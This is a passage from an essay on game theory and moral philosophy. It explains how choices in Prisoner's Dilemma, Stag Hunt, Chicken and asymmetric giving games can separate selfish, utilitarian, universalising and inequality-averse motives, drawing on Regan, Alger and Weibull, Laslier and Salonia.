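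Kuhn and Moresi observed that legal penalties for defection can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a cooperative game, and argued that the role of the law may depend on the kind of dilemma. In reply, *The Law of Damages and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1997) supports their analysis and argues that the law of damages, as economists understand it, already does this job. Suppose the players have contracted to cooperate, and anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay him enough to leave him as well off as if she had kept the contract. That payment is 3 in both the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix and the 3, 0, 8, 1 matrix. In the first, defecting would leave a selfish player with 1 instead of 3, so she keeps the contract. In the second, it would leave her with 5, so she breaks the contract and pays. Damages lead a selfish player to treat a cooperator exactly as a utilitarian would, so an experimenter who wants to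 separate the two has to rule out compensation after the game.

### Why many definitions exclude the upper region

Many authors add 2R > T + S (or 2R ≥ T + S) to the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the condition RCA after Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod, who used it. The usual reason for adding it is that without it, two players in a repeated game could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating in every round. Researchers could then no longer use the rate of mutual cooperation to measure how well the players were doing.

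The condition is reasonable for that purpose, but it excludes the only symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a utilitarian defects against a cooperator. Under this condition, a utilitarian and someone who follows the unconditional rule will always make the same choice when the other player cooperates.

Definitions rarely, if ever, exclude the lower region. In the encyclopedia entry, Steven Kuhn says he knows of no definition that requires P to be at most half of T + S, a condition he calls G2 after the philosopher David Gauthier. When both conditions hold, each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as she loses by her own. Gauthier gave the game a central place in his moral philosophy because of this property. In *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Kuhn adds that Gauthier first used the game as a model of morality's seemingly contradictory properties and later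 treated it as a special problem for the view that moral behaviour is individually rational.

The difference in treatment makes sense if the aim is to keep mutual cooperation as the best outcome, since mutual cooperation is still best in the lower region. But anyone who wants to infer a player's motives from a cooperative choice has to state where T + S lies relative to both 2R and 2P.

### Taking turns

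If two players repeat the 3, 0, 8, 1 game and take turns defecting, each gets 8 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 4 per round, compared with 3 if they always cooperate. Averaging assumes that the value of a payoff in one round doesn't depend on what happened in the others. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this is somewhat plausible for money but not for many other things, since whether someone prefers water or wine may depend on what she has already had. Comparing 4 with 3 seems fair when the payoffs are money or points.

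A selfish player with some foresight will take turns. Let d again be the probability that another round follows, and suppose both players adapt GRIM by defecting for ever once anyone breaks the pattern. When it is A's turn to cooperate, keeping to the pattern gives her an expected 0 + 8d + 0 + 8d³ + …, and breaking it gives 1 + d + d² + …, so she keeps to it if d is at least 1/7. When it is her turn to defect, she has no reason to deviate. Steady cooperation under the same threat requires d to be at least 5/7, because she would get 3 in every round by cooperating and 8 followed by a series of 1s by defecting. Turn-taking in this game is therefore even weaker evidence of a moral objective than steady cooperation.

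Two followers of the reciprocity rule can also end up taking turns defecting without intending to. If both play tit-for-tat but one defects by mistake in the first round, each then copies the other's last move, so they alternate from then on. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma they lose a point per round on average by alternating, but here they gain one.

Maximizing joint welfare gives the utilitarian no particular reason to take turns. Any round with exactly one defector produces a total of 8, so the same player could defect every time without lowering the total. She might still take turns because the pattern is easy to coordinate on, or because she thinks points matter less to someone who already has many. A player who would accept a smaller total to get equal turns is following a fairness rule.

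Experimenters can use the last round to tell these players apart, provided that they announce it only when it arrives. If the players knew from the start which round was last, selfish players would defect in it, and would then have no reason to cooperate in any earlier round. Suppose A learns that this is the last round and that the other player has already defected. Her choice depends on her objective and on whose turn it was to defect.

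| Objective | It was his turn to defect | It was her turn to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect |
| Joint welfare | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Equal turns | Cooperate | Defect |

The selfish player defects, taking 1 rather than 0, because there is no future round for her choice to affect. The utilitarian cooperates even when the other player has defected out of turn, since defecting would cut the total from 8 to 2. The follower of the fairness rule cooperates when it is her turn to yield and otherwise defects, even though defecting gains her only 1 point and loses the other player 7.

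In this test, tit-for-tat requires the same moves from A as the equal-turns rule, because when the players take turns defecting, each cooperates after the other cooperates and defects after the other defects. To distinguish the two rules, the experimenter can have the other player cooperate once when it is his turn to defect. In the next round, A should cooperate under tit-for-tat, because the other player has just cooperated, but defect under the equal-turns rule, because it is her turn.

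## Chicken and Stag Hunt, where the answer depends on expectations

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which each can catch alone. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Hunting the stag and swerving are the cooperative actions. The payoffs in a Stag Hunt are ordered R > T > P > S, so a selfish player wants to do whatever the other player does. In Chicken the order is T > R > S > P, so she wants to do the opposite. She has no dominant action in either game, so if both players move at once, she has to predict what the other will do.

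Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that the other player will cooperate. The selfish player cooperates if

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P) > 0,

and the utilitarian cooperates if

q(2R − T − S) + (1 − q)(T + S − 2P) > 0.

The four bracketed terms are the same comparisons that determine what the selfish player and the utilitarian each do against a known cooperator or a known defector. If both brackets in a line have the same sign, q makes no difference. If the signs differ, the player switches action at some value of q, and the two players generally switch at different values. An experimenter who controls what A expects can therefore separate them even in games where their response patterns are identical.

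### Stag Hunt

The payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2 make a Stag Hunt.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Asking A how she would respond to each action reveals little here, because a selfish player, a utilitarian and a follower of the reciprocity rule would all cooperate with a cooperator and defect on a defector. The utilitarian does so because cooperating with a cooperator gives a total of 8 rather than 3, and defecting on a defector gives a total of 4 rather than 3.

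The selfish player and the utilitarian can choose differently when they are unsure whether the other player will cooperate. The selfish player expects 4q from cooperating and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from defecting, so she cooperates if q is above 2/3. The utilitarian expects a total of 8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5q from cooperating and 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q from defecting, so she cooperates if q is above 1/6. Her threshold is lower because cooperating with a cooperator raises the pair's total by 5 but A's own payoff by only 1, while cooperating with a defector lowers the total by 1 but A's payoff by 2. Followers of the unconditional rule cooperate at any q, and so do universalisers, who only compare R = 4 with P = 2.

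| Objective | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Joint welfare | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Unconditional or universalisation rule | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The choices at 0.1 and 0.4 are enough to tell the rows apart. The choice at 0.8 helps detect players who defect whatever they expect, for example because they always pick the action with the better worst case (2 rather than 0). The reciprocity rule has no row because it does not specify how likely the other player must be to cooperate before a player owes cooperation in return.

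To set these beliefs, the experimenter can show A the choices of ten earlier participants and pair her with one of them at random. If four of the ten cooperated, q is 0.4. The participant paired with A should actually receive the payoff, because a utilitarian has no reason to count points that nobody gets.

### Chicken

With R = 2, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, the selfish player defects on a cooperator, to get 4 rather than 2, and cooperates with a defector, to get 1 rather than 0. The utilitarian does the same, because the total payoff is 5 rather than 4 in the first case and 5 rather than 0 in the second. In any game of Chicken, T and S are both larger than P, so the utilitarian always cooperates with a defector. She responds the same way as the selfish player whenever T + S > 2R.

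Their thresholds still differ. The selfish player expects 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from cooperating and 4q from defecting, so she cooperates if q is below 1/3. The utilitarian expects a total of 4q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − q from cooperating and 5q from defecting, so she cooperates if q is below 5/6. If A believes the other driver will swerve with probability 0.6, she keeps going if she is selfish and swerves if she is a utilitarian.

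Raising R to 3 leaves the game a Chicken but removes the utilitarian's threshold. Mutual cooperation now totals 6, more than the 5 from one-sided defection, so she cooperates whatever she expects the other player to do. The selfish player still has a threshold, now at 1/2. Most of the Chicken scenarios that Cobben and colleagues generated are of this second kind, so in them a utilitarian and a follower of the unconditional rule would make the same choice whatever they expect.

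| Objective | Stag Hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) | Chicken (2, 1, 4, 0) | Chicken (3, 1, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Cooperates if q > 2/3 | Cooperates if q < 1/3 | Cooperates if q < 1/2 |
| Joint welfare | Cooperates if q > 1/6 | Cooperates if q < 5/6 | Always cooperates |
| Unconditional rule | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |

All these thresholds assume that a player values each extra point equally. A selfish player who likes risk may cooperate in the Stag Hunt at q = 0.4, because cooperating offers a chance of 4. A selfish player who dislikes risk may cooperate in the first Chicken game at q = 0.6, because cooperating guarantees her at least 1. Either player could be mistaken for a utilitarian in one game but not in both. Let v(n) be the value a selfish player places on n points. To cooperate in the Stag Hunt at 0.4, she needs v(4) − v(3) to be more than one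 and a half times v(2) − v(0). To cooperate in Chicken at 0.6, she needs v(1) − v(0) to be more than one and a half times v(4) − v(2). If she prefers more points to fewer, these conditions contradict each other, because the first makes the step in value from 3 to 4 points larger than the step from 0 to 1, and the second makes it smaller. An experimenter who uses both games therefore does not have to measure attitudes to risk separately, provided that A maximises expected value of some kind.

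As q rises, the utilitarian becomes more willing to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but less willing in the first Chicken game. Someone who simply cooperates more when she expects more cooperation, as a follower of the reciprocity rule presumably would, becomes more willing in both games.

### Universalising a randomised choice

A universaliser who can randomise asks which probability x of cooperating would serve her best if everyone used it. When both players cooperate independently with probability x, her expected payoff is

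K(x) = x²R + x(1 − x)(S + T) + (1 − x)²P.

S and T have the same coefficient because she is as likely to be the only cooperator as the only defector. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P)).

This is her best choice if S + T is larger than both 2R and 2P. Otherwise she does best with a pure action. In the first Chicken game, the formula gives a 5/6 probability of swerving, and she expects about 2.08 points if everyone does the same, compared with 2 if everyone always swerves. In the second Chicken game, S + T is smaller than 2R, so she always cooperates.

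The universaliser's 5/6 is also the utilitarian's threshold. To see why, suppose two utilitarians both cooperate with probability x. If both raise x slightly, the pair's expected total changes by twice as much as if only one did. At the best common probability, a small joint change makes no difference to the total, so a small change by one player makes no difference either. Each utilitarian is then indifferent between her two actions, so q is at her threshold. Cooperating with probability 5/6 is therefore an equilibrium for two utilitarians, and it is the only one in which both use the same probability. The same was true of the 3, 0, 8, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma, where three quarters was both the utilitarian's threshold and the universaliser's choice.

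In the Stag Hunt the formula again gives the utilitarian's threshold, 1/6, but here it is the worst common probability, so a universaliser would never choose it. K is about 1.92 at 1/6, compared with 2 if both players always defect and 4 if both always cooperate. Two utilitarians who each cooperated with probability 1/6 would be in equilibrium, but an unstable one, because any change in their expectations would push both towards always cooperating or always defecting.

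The two players share a number but still behave differently when the experimenter sets the belief. In the first Chicken game, the utilitarian always cooperates at q = 0.6 and never at q = 0.9, while the universaliser cooperates five times in six at both. The experimenter learns very little from one choice by someone who randomises, so has to repeat the question or let A choose a probability directly.

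In some games a universaliser has to randomise to get anything at all. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a person wins a prize only by being the only one to do so. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best common rule is to send a name with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. The calculation is easy with two actions, but Istrate proves that finding the best common mixture is NP-hard with many actions. No known method is fast for every game, which counts against the idea that people actually reason this way.

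### Partial universalisers and partial altruists

The partial universaliser whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* has the utility

(1 − k) u(x, y) + k u(x, x),

where x and y can now be probabilities of cooperating, and k is again the weight on the universalised payoff, which they call her "degree of morality". They arrived at this formula through a model of evolution. If people with the same preferences are more likely than chance to meet, selection favours a k equal to the strength of that tendency, which is one half for full siblings whose parents paired at random.

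The second term contains x twice, so the utility is quadratic in her probability of cooperating. *Homo moralis* can therefore strictly prefer a randomised choice to either pure action, which is impossible under standard expected-utility theory. She randomises only if S + T > R + P, which holds in the first Chicken game but not in the Stag Hunt. In the first Chicken game, two players with the same k each cooperate in equilibrium with probability (1 + 4k)/(3 + 3k), which rises from 1/3 for selfish players to 5/6 for full universalisers. Two altruists who each weight the other's payoff by r have the same symmetric equilibrium if r equals k.

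In the Stag Hunt the two motives have different effects. A partial utilitarian with weight r cooperates if q exceeds (2 − r)/(3 + 3r), and *homo moralis* cooperates if q exceeds (2 − 4k)/(3 − 3k). Both thresholds start at 2/3. The first falls only to 1/6, when the utilitarian weighs both payoffs equally (r = 1). The second reaches zero at k = 1/2, and beyond that point *homo moralis* cooperates even if certain that the other player will defect. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, find the same contrast in coordination games with any number of players. Enough morality removes the inefficient equilibrium, but altruism does not, because an altruist who expects everyone else to choose the worse action only does harm by choosing the better one.

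A partial universaliser can still be mistaken for a utilitarian in the Stag Hunt, because her threshold is exactly 1/6 if k is 3/7. The first Chicken game distinguishes them. Her probability of cooperating falls gradually as q rises, from about 92% at q = 0.2 to 66% at 0.6 and 46% at 0.9, while the utilitarian always cooperates at 0.2 and 0.6 and never at 0.9.

Neither motive reliably improves the outcome. If a full universaliser meets a player who defects in the Stag Hunt, she gets 0 and he gets 3. If she had defected too, each would have got 2, raising the total from 3 to 4. Alger and Weibull describe a larger version, in which a single moralist among selfish players chooses the better action alone and lowers everyone else's payoff by not matching them.

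Altruism can also undermine cooperation in a repeated game. One of Alger and Weibull's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 6, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 2. Selfish players who use GRIM can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. Suppose instead that each player gives the other's payoff half as much weight as her own. Facing a defector, she values defecting at 2 + 1 = 3 and cooperating at 0 + 5 = 5, so she would not carry out GRIM's threat. She still values defecting on a cooperator at 10 and cooperating with him at 9. Altruism has turned the game into Chicken, and GRIM cannot sustain cooperation however likely another round is. The same holds for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3. It also holds for players who universalise with k between 1/3 and 1/2, if they choose only between the pure actions.

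This result depends on the payoffs and on GRIM. With R = 8 and P = 4 instead, altruism only makes cooperation easier to sustain. Even so, a pair's failure to cooperate in a repeated game in an experiment is not good evidence that they are selfish.

Moralists can also lead a group out of a bad convention. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, the better action is worth four times as much as the worse one when others match it. Someone with k = 0.25 will switch to the better action even if no one else has, and a selfish person will switch once a fifth of the others have. If a fifth of the population are moral enough to switch first, the rest will follow, even if they are all selfish.

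### Two utilitarians at the worse equilibrium

Suppose two utilitarians play the Stag Hunt, and each is nearly certain that the other will defect. Both therefore defect, for a total payoff of 4, when cooperating together would have given 8. Neither could have raised the total alone, because cooperating with a defector gives a total of only 3. Each has done what her objective recommends, but both look selfish to an observer.

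Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, presented this as a problem for utilitarian theory. In his example, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Under act utilitarianism, each should push if the other does and not push if the other doesn't. Both therefore comply with the theory if both push, but they also comply if neither does, even though that outcome is worth 4 units less. If they act on probabilities, each should push only if the other's chance of pushing is above 3/8.

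Regan distinguishes two things one might want from a utilitarian theory. One is that anyone who follows it does the most good she can, given what others do. The other is that if everyone follows it, the group does the most good it can. Act utilitarianism meets only the first condition. The best collective result is always compatible with everyone following act utilitarianism, because no single person can improve on that result by changing her action, but some worse results are compatible with it too.

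Regan quotes J. L. Mackie, who argued that rational people of goodwill who know this about each other would reach the better outcome because they are on the same side. They probably would, but Regan objects that Mackie never derives this from act utilitarianism. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, act utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push.

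A second response appeals to symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so the theory must give them the same instruction, and pushing is the better one to give to both. Regan answers with a game in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The totals have the same order as in the first Chicken game. Under the symmetry argument both push, for 3, although either could then raise the total to 4 by not pushing. If both randomise with the same probability, the best expected value is 3.2, when each pushes with probability 4/5, because they reach 4 only when they act differently despite their identical positions.

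Another proposal, which Regan attributes to Peter Singer and others, is to credit each participant with a share of what the group achieves. This does not solve Whiff's problem, because if Poof doesn't push, there is nothing to share. It can also make matters worse. Suppose sixty people can together produce a benefit of 50, fifty-nine are already taking part, and Jones could produce 1 by himself elsewhere. His share of the benefit would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so under this proposal he should stay away, even though his joining would secure all 50.

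### Rule utilitarianism as the remedy

A rule utilitarian pushes the button, and in the Stag Hunt she cooperates, because the total is largest if everyone does. Two rule utilitarians therefore avoid the worse equilibrium without having to predict each other. But in the Stag Hunt at q = 0.1, cooperating gives an expected total of 3.5 and defecting gives 3.9, so an act utilitarian defects. The game at this q therefore separates act utilitarians from universalisers, and also from rule utilitarians of this simple kind, who choose as universalisers do.

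The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of rule utilitarianism that avoids this loss. According to Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, Harsanyi divided people into flexible agents, who follow the theory, and rigid agents, who behave as they would anyway. Flexible agents choose the best joint strategy for themselves, given what the rigid ones do. Suppose a fraction f of people are flexible, everyone else defects, and people meet at random to play the Stag Hunt. If the flexible agents cooperate, a pair of them gains 4 compared with mutual defection, and a mixed pair loses 1. These pairs occur with frequencies f² and 2f(1 − f), so cooperating is the better joint strategy only if f exceeds 1/3. A rule utilitarian of Harsanyi's kind may therefore defect when she thinks few others share her theory, and an experimenter could mistake her for an act utilitarian or a selfish player.

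Regan accepts this but thinks it leaves out a step. Each flexible agent has to know who else is flexible, and knowing that someone is kind and rational is not enough, because that person might be an act utilitarian. Regan's instruction therefore becomes "find out who else is following this instruction, then act with them", which refers to itself. Harsanyi considered coordination problems rare and unimportant, but Regan finds them in voting, paying taxes and obeying regulations, since even after two people agree on a plan, each still has to ask whether the other will follow it.

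Regan's own theory, "co-operative utilitarianism", requires each agent to find out who is willing and able to cooperate, and then to do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. He argues that a theory that only prescribes acts cannot guarantee the best result for its followers, however many there are. His procedure is demanding, and he later conceded that his proof that it can work assumes unrealistic conditions.

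Act utilitarians may not need a new theory if they can talk. Regan prefers his own view, but he argues that act utilitarians can make useful promises. If two friends agree on Friday to have lunch on Monday, each becomes more likely to go, which gives the other a better reason to go. This is true even if both know that a mild hangover would count as an excuse. Each friend does what she expects to be best both before and after the agreement, which changes only their expectations. In the Stag Hunt, each utilitarian would only have to convince the other that her own chance of cooperating is above 1/6.

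It is less clear why an agreement should change what act utilitarians expect, since each knows that the other will keep it only if doing so then seems best. A successful precedent might help, but *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* argues that a society of ideal act utilitarians could never establish one. The argument draws on the philosopher D. H. Hodgson, who thought that ordinary principles of individual rationality could not explain coordination in such games. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes Gauthier's 1975 reply that individually rational players can coordinate on whichever outcome stands out. Regan treats it as an empirical question whether a particular group has some means of moving between equilibria, and sees no logical reason why it could not. This seems right, though on this view the means must come from something other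 than the act-utilitarian principle.

Others conclude that not all reasons are individual. *Group-Based Reasons for Action* uses Regan's payoffs to argue that players never reach the answer that seems obviously correct by comparing their own options against each thing the other might do. They reach it by asking what they should do together. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, adds that an act utilitarian treats other people's behaviour as fixed, although other moral agents are also deciding what to do for moral reasons. Hayward proposes a dualist view in which individual reasons and "team-reasons" are both fundamental.

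Asking what everyone should do does not always settle the matter either. In one of Istrate's games, there are two actions that each give both players 5 if they both choose it. If they choose different ones, one player gets only 1 and the other gets 2. Universalisers and rule utilitarians then need a convention or a conversation as much as act utilitarians do.

Team reasoning also complicates the belief test. Someone who reasons as a member of a team may cooperate with a partner who is thinking through the same problem, yet defect when the experimenter draws her partner's choice from a list of past decisions, because there is no longer anyone to reason with. At q = 0.1 she would look like an act utilitarian. To distinguish her from one, the experimenter can have her play the Stag Hunt again with a live partner and ask her how likely he is to cooperate. If she says less than 1/6 and cooperates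 anyway, maximising the expected total cannot explain her choice.

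## Asymmetric games

Chicken and the Stag Hunt separate the objectives only if the experimenter controls what A expects. An asymmetric game can separate them without this control. If the two players face different payoffs, cooperating may raise the total payoff in one role and lower it in the other, so A's choices in both roles reveal a lot about A's objective.

Suppose the row player can give up 2 points so that the column player gains 6, and the column player can give up 4 points so that the row player gains 3. Giving up the points is the cooperative action.

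| | Column gives | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row gives** | 1, 2 | −2, 6 |
| **Row keeps** | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

The row player's payoffs are R = 1, S = −2, T = 3 and P = 0, and the column player's are R = 2, S = −4, T = 6 and P = 0. Both players' payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for both. Their combined payoff is 3 if both give, 4 if only the row player gives, −1 if only the column player gives and 0 if neither does.

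A selfish player keeps her points in both roles. A utilitarian gives as row, because giving raises the total by 4 whatever the column player does. She keeps as column, because giving would lower the total by 1 whatever the row player does. A follower of the unconditional rule gives in both roles.

| Objective | As row | As column |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keep | Keep |
| Joint welfare | Give | Keep |
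| Unconditional rule | Give | Give |

The remaining pair of answers, keeping as the row player and giving as the column player, fits none of the three objectives. It may indicate carelessness, but some other motives discussed below also produce it. A should have a different partner in each role so that she can't treat the two gifts as an exchange.

Suppose the row player pays c₁ to give b₁, and the column player pays c₂ to give b₂. Whenever c₁ < b₂ < c₂ < b₁ (here 2 < 3 < 4 < 6), the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for both players, and a utilitarian gives only as row. With these numbers, a partial utilitarian who weights the other player's payoff by r gives as row if r is above 1/3 and as column if r is above 4/3, so she makes the same choices as a full utilitarian if r is between those values. If the row player instead pays 10 to give 13, and the column player pays 12 to give 11, that range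 shrinks to between 0.77 and 1.09.

### Additive payoffs and decomposed games

A's expectations don't matter here because the payoffs are additive, as in the 3, 0, 4, 1 matrix. Neither gift changes how much the other takes from its giver or adds for its recipient. Any objective that adds up the payoffs with fixed weights therefore has a dominant action, and the unconditional rule has one by definition. The reciprocity rule does not, because it responds directly to the other player's action.

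An additive game can be split into two choices, which psychologists call a decomposed game. The row player can take −2 and give the column player 6, or leave both with 0. The column player can take −4 and give the row player 3, or leave both with 0. Adding the results of the two choices gives the payoffs in the original matrix. Each choice is a dictator game, in which one person decides both payoffs and the other has no move.

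Researchers use choices of this kind to measure social value orientation, which is how much a person values someone else's payoff relative to her own. A common instrument is the SVO Slider Measure, which Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) describe as a series of 6 or 15 generalised dictator games. In one of them, the chooser picks a payoff between 50 and 100 for herself, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. A selfish player takes 100. A utilitarian has no preference, since the total is always 150. Other games therefore have to vary how much one person gains for each unit the other loses.

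In the dictator format, the other person does nothing, so neither the reciprocity rule nor the rule against defecting on a cooperator applies to A's choices. The experimenter therefore can't use those choices to tell whether she follows either rule.

### Universalising when the roles differ

The universalisation rule is missing from the table because it isn't yet defined for this game. Under this rule, A imagines that everyone chooses her action, but the row player can pay 2 to give 6 while the column player can pay 4 to give 3, so neither can choose the other's action.

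If both players' actions are called "giving", A would compare 1 with 0 as row and 2 with 0 as column, so she would give in both roles. But the actions could also be described by their effect on the total. "Raising the total" would mean giving as row and keeping as column, and "lowering the total" would mean the opposite. If both players raise it, row gets −2 and column gets 6, and if both lower it, row gets 3 and column gets −4. A would then lower the total as row and raise it as column, which means keeping her points in both roles. Relabelling the actions, without changing the payoffs, makes a follower of the unconditional rule look selfish.

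Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, criticises earlier models of universalisation for depending on labels in this way. One example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the one who prefers that place gets 2 and the other gets 1; otherwise both get 0. If "the same action" means going to the same place, each universaliser goes to their own favourite and they miss each other. Roemer suggests relabelling the actions as "my favourite" and "my least favourite", which makes the game symmetric. However, two people who choose the same relabelled action never meet, so the best common rule is to choose each action with probability one half, which gives each person an expected payoff of only 0.75.

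### Choosing a plan before the roles are drawn

Alger and Weibull proposed the main fix, which is to have A choose a plan for both roles before a random draw assigns them. Both players then have the same four plans to choose from, so "what if everyone used this plan?" has a definite answer. A is equally likely to be the row or column player, so if both players use the same plan, her expected payoff is half the pair's total.

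| Plan as row | Plan as column | Payoffs if both use it | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | Give | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Give | Keep | −2, 6 | 2 |
| Keep | Give | 3, −4 | −0.5 |
| Keep | Keep | 0, 0 | 0 |

Under the repaired rule, A gives as the row player and keeps as the column player. This is the utilitarian's plan, and it averages 2, compared with 1.5 for always giving.

Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves a more general link that also covers partial universalisers, who put a weight k on what would happen if everyone used their plan. If a plan is an equilibrium when both players use it, its two actions are also an equilibrium between altruists who know their roles and give each other's payoff a weight r = k. Suppose player A considers changing only her plan's action for the row role. If she turns out to be row, the change affects her payoff directly. If she turns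 out to be column, it affects her payoff only if the other player has made the same change, and she gives that possibility a weight of k. She therefore maximises the row player's payoff plus k times the column player's, as an altruist in the row role does.

In the giving game, A plans to give as row if 6k is more than 2. A never plans to give as column, because that would require 3k to be more than 4, and k is at most 1. The partial utilitarian has the same thresholds for weights up to 1, so no choice in this game can distinguish the two once A plans for both roles.

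The converse of Laslier's result is false. An altruist who knows her role considers changing one action, whereas a universaliser choosing a plan for both roles also considers changing both actions at once. Laslier's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 2.5 and P = 1. Altruists can sustain mutual cooperation if r is at least 1/4, but universalisers need k to be at least 1/3, because a universaliser with a lower k would gain by defecting in both roles. Mutual defection is an equilibrium between altruists for r up to 2/3, but between universalisers only for k up to 1/2. At a common weight of 0.6, mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium only between altruists. This difference cannot arise in the giving game, because the value of one gift never depends on the other.

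A random draw of roles can also change what a universaliser does in a symmetric game. Suppose two players of the 3, 0, 8, 1 Prisoner's Dilemma draw colours, one blue and one green. If both follow the plan "cooperate if blue, defect if green", they average 4 each, as they would by taking turns, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A universaliser who would have cooperated without the colours now defects when she draws green, although no payoff has changed. Laslier shows that altruists are unaffected, since an altruist who plans for both roles before the draw makes the same choices as one who already knows her role. Experimenters who draw roles at random, as several have, therefore need to be careful if they want to distinguish universalisers from utilitarians.

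### Whether the repaired rule is still a rule

Choosing a plan partly answers the objection that Kant's test applies to maxims rather than actions, because Laslier treats a plan covering both roles as a maxim. But a player who chooses the best plan still considers only payoffs. Grillo (2026) remarks in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* that economists' "Kantian" agents in general choose by the consequences of everyone acting alike, which is closer to rule-consequentialism than to the categorical imperative.

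The objection is stronger against the repaired rule than against the original. In a symmetric game, a universaliser compares only her own payoffs in a single position. A universaliser who plans for both roles must weigh payoffs in one role against those in the other, and Salonia points out that this requires the same comparisons between people as Harsanyi's utilitarianism. If the column player's gains and losses are all divided by ten, the best plan changes to keeping as row and giving as column, which is worth 1.3 on average. The utilitarian's choices reverse in the same way. With full weight on universalisation, the repaired rule therefore ranks plans exactly as a rule utilitarian would, so it still differs from act utilitarianism in the Stag Hunt.

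Salonia's foundation for universalisation starts from a person's ranking of actions rather than outcomes, and sets out conditions under which she behaves as if she maximised a weighted average of her expected payoff and a hypothetical one, as *homo moralis* does. The hypothetical payoff is what she would get if the other player chose an equivalent action, and a separate function specifies which actions are equivalent. Salonia (2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses a condition called extended consequentialism, under which a person must be indifferent between two actions if they have the same actual and hypothetical consequences, so she is a consequentialist only in a sense that includes hypothetical consequences.

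This difference affects behaviour. In another of Salonia's examples, two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose A believes the other player is equally likely to choose middle or right. Middle and right would each give her a 50% chance of 1, and left would give her 0. A full universaliser still chooses left, because it is the only action that gives her 1 if both players choose it. No selfish, utilitarian or inequality-averse player would choose left, since each prefers both players getting 1 to both getting 0. A partial universaliser also chooses left if k is above 1/3.

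Salonia also proposes a definition of "the same action" that needs neither labels nor a draw. Two players act alike if each gives up the same amount relative to their best possible outcome. In the giving game, the best outcome is 3 for row and 6 for column, and giving lowers row's payoff by 2 and column's by 4. Column can therefore match row's gift by giving with probability one half. Row would then expect −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so A keeps as row. As column she gives half the time, because she imagines row giving for certain, which would bring her −2 + 6 = 4. This is almost the reverse of the utilitarian plan. But Salonia also allows other measures of sacrifice. If players measure sacrifice as a share of their best payoff, each gives up two thirds by giving. Giving then counts as the same action in both roles, and A gives in both.

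Grillo objects that such rules don't guarantee that everyone gains from cooperating. With known roles, the utilitarian plan leaves row with −2, when she would have had 0 if nobody had given anything. Grillo instead counts actions as alike if they divide the gains over mutual defection in agreed proportions. If the players agree to aim for mutual giving, which gains row 1 and column 2, both give. This is fairer to row, but the players must already have agreed on a target.

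A universaliser may thus give in both roles, in neither, only as row, or only as column (and then only sometimes), depending on what she counts as the same action. Her answers in the giving game cannot show that she universalises unless the experimenter knows how she defines "the same action".

### Inequality aversion as a rival explanation

A player may also care about how the payoffs are distributed. Suppose A wants to minimize the gap between the two payoffs, or to maximize the lower one. In the giving game, both aims lead to the same choices. If she expects the other player to give, she gives too, in either role, because payoffs of 1 and 2 are nearly equal and neither is negative. She then looks like a follower of the unconditional rule. If she expects him to keep, she keeps, because both then get 0, and she looks like a selfish player.

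She can imitate a utilitarian as well. Suppose the row player starts with 10 extra points.

| | Column gives | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row gives** | 11, 2 | 8, 6 |
| **Row keeps** | 13, −4 | 10, 0 |

The extra points are the same in every cell, so they don't affect the selfish player, the utilitarian or the follower of the unconditional rule. But they make the row player richer in every cell. As the row player, A gives, which narrows the gap by 8 and raises the lower payoff by 6. As the column player, she keeps, because she is already poorer and giving would lower her payoff further. The utilitarian makes the same choices, and A makes them whatever she expects the other player to do.

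Moving the 10 points to the column player exposes her.

| | Column gives | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row gives** | 1, 12 | −2, 16 |
| **Row keeps** | 3, 6 | 0, 10 |

The column player is now always richer, so A keeps as row and gives as column. A utilitarian still does the opposite.

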